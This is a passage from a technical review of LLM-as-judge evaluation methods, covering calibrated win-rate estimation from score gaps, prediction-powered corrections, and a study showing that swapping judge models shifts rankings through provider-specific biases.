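Later studies haven't overturned the bound, but some avoid its assumption of random labelling. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) uses a policy to decide which items need the expensive rater. This helps most when the judge is much less accurate on some items than on others and the developer can tell which. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to rankings in which earlier votes determine which models to compare next. Adding judges is less promising. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel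 of nine provided only about as much information as two independent judges, and did no better than its best member.

### Estimating a win rate from score gaps

A verdict of "A wins" doesn't show how strongly the judge prefers A. Sood proposes using the strength of the preference, Z, to estimate the win rate. Z can be a direct pairwise score or the gap between two pointwise scores. A small labelled set is used to fit a calibration map from Z to the probability that A wins:

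P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βZ))

The estimated win rate is the average of these probabilities over all pairs. A tie always gives 50%.

In Sood's data, where scores run from 0 to 1, β is 4.26, so a lead of 0.1 gives A a 60% chance of being preferred. Suppose A leads by 0.1 in 30% of pairs, ties in 50% and trails by 0.1 in 20%. Counting each lead as a win and each tie as half a win gives A a win rate of 55%. Averaging the probabilities gives 51%, because a lead of 0.1 is only weak evidence that people would prefer A.

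The method assumes that the labelled pairs are separate from the ones used to estimate the win rate, and that a given gap in judge scores corresponds to the same rate of human preference in both sets. The second assumption is harder to meet. If a judge underrates model A, people might prefer A in 60% of the pairs that the judge scores as ties, but the map would still give 50%.

Prediction-powered inference would correct this error if the developer had labels for the same two models. Chen, Lu and colleagues combine the two ideas by converting every judge score into a predicted human score and averaging the predictions. They then add the average of the human score minus the predicted score on the labelled items. In their simulations, this method gave narrower intervals than a tuned weight when the relationship between judge and human scores was curved.

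Sood's evidence for the method is thin. The paper has no simulations, doesn't test direct pairwise scores, and never compares an estimated win rate with a known one. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, so the data don't show how well the method predicts human preferences.

The judge, GPT-4.1-nano, gave the higher score to the answer GPT-5 preferred in 22 of the 26 same-prompt pairs that it didn't tie. But 18 of those 22 were comparisons with a deliberately unhelpful system. On the other eight pairs it matched GPT-5 four times, no better than guessing. These results show only that this judge could recognise a very bad answer. They don't establish Sood's conclusion that judges are better at comparing answers than at scoring them.

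### Reusing a correction with a new judge

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested what happens when a developer changes only the judge. Five judges compared answers from nine systems in 4,000 Chatbot Arena pairs and saw each pair in both orders. A human had voted for one of the answers in every pair. Han and Kim registered their hypotheses before collecting the judges' verdicts, although they later dropped a sixth judge.

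They predicted that the judges' rankings of the systems would stay close to the human ranking, with a median Kendall's tau above 0.8. The median was 0.67, and individual judges' values ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The table converts each tau into the number of system pairs, out of 36, that the judge ranked in the opposite order from people. It also shows, in percentage points of win rate, how much higher each judge scored a provider's systems than human voters did.

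| Judge | Pairs in the opposite order | Anthropic systems | Google systems | OpenAI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |

Replacing Haiku with Luna therefore reverses the order of at least 13 of the 36 pairs. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, so another setting might have produced a better ranking. With only nine systems, random mistakes could also explain the judges' rankings, but the differences between providers are too large and consistent to be random.

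A developer who changes judges needs a new correction. Haiku underrates Anthropic's systems by an average of 10.4 points, so its correction adds 10.4. Luna overrates them by 24.5 points, so adding Haiku's correction would raise the error to 34.9. Even with the same judge, a correction for one pair of models may be wrong for another, because Haiku underrates Anthropic's systems but overrates Google's.

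Han and Kim planned to test prediction-powered inference but didn't, so their study shows that judges' biases differ but doesn't measure how well a reused correction performs.

As with other corrections, the developer can reuse the human labels for a new judge, but here that judge has to grade all the pairs, not only the labelled ones. Han and Kim paid about $157 for 60,000 verdicts, so judging all 10,000 pairs from the earlier example in both orders would cost only about $52 at the same average price.

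Collecting more verdicts from the new judge doesn't remove the need to recalculate the correction. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna failed to settle on the system people preferred in 16 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference. Checking one judge against another isn't enough either. Haiku and Flash-Lite both matched the human preference on 22 of the 23 pairs, but they made the same mistake on the remaining pair, so comparing them would not have revealed it.
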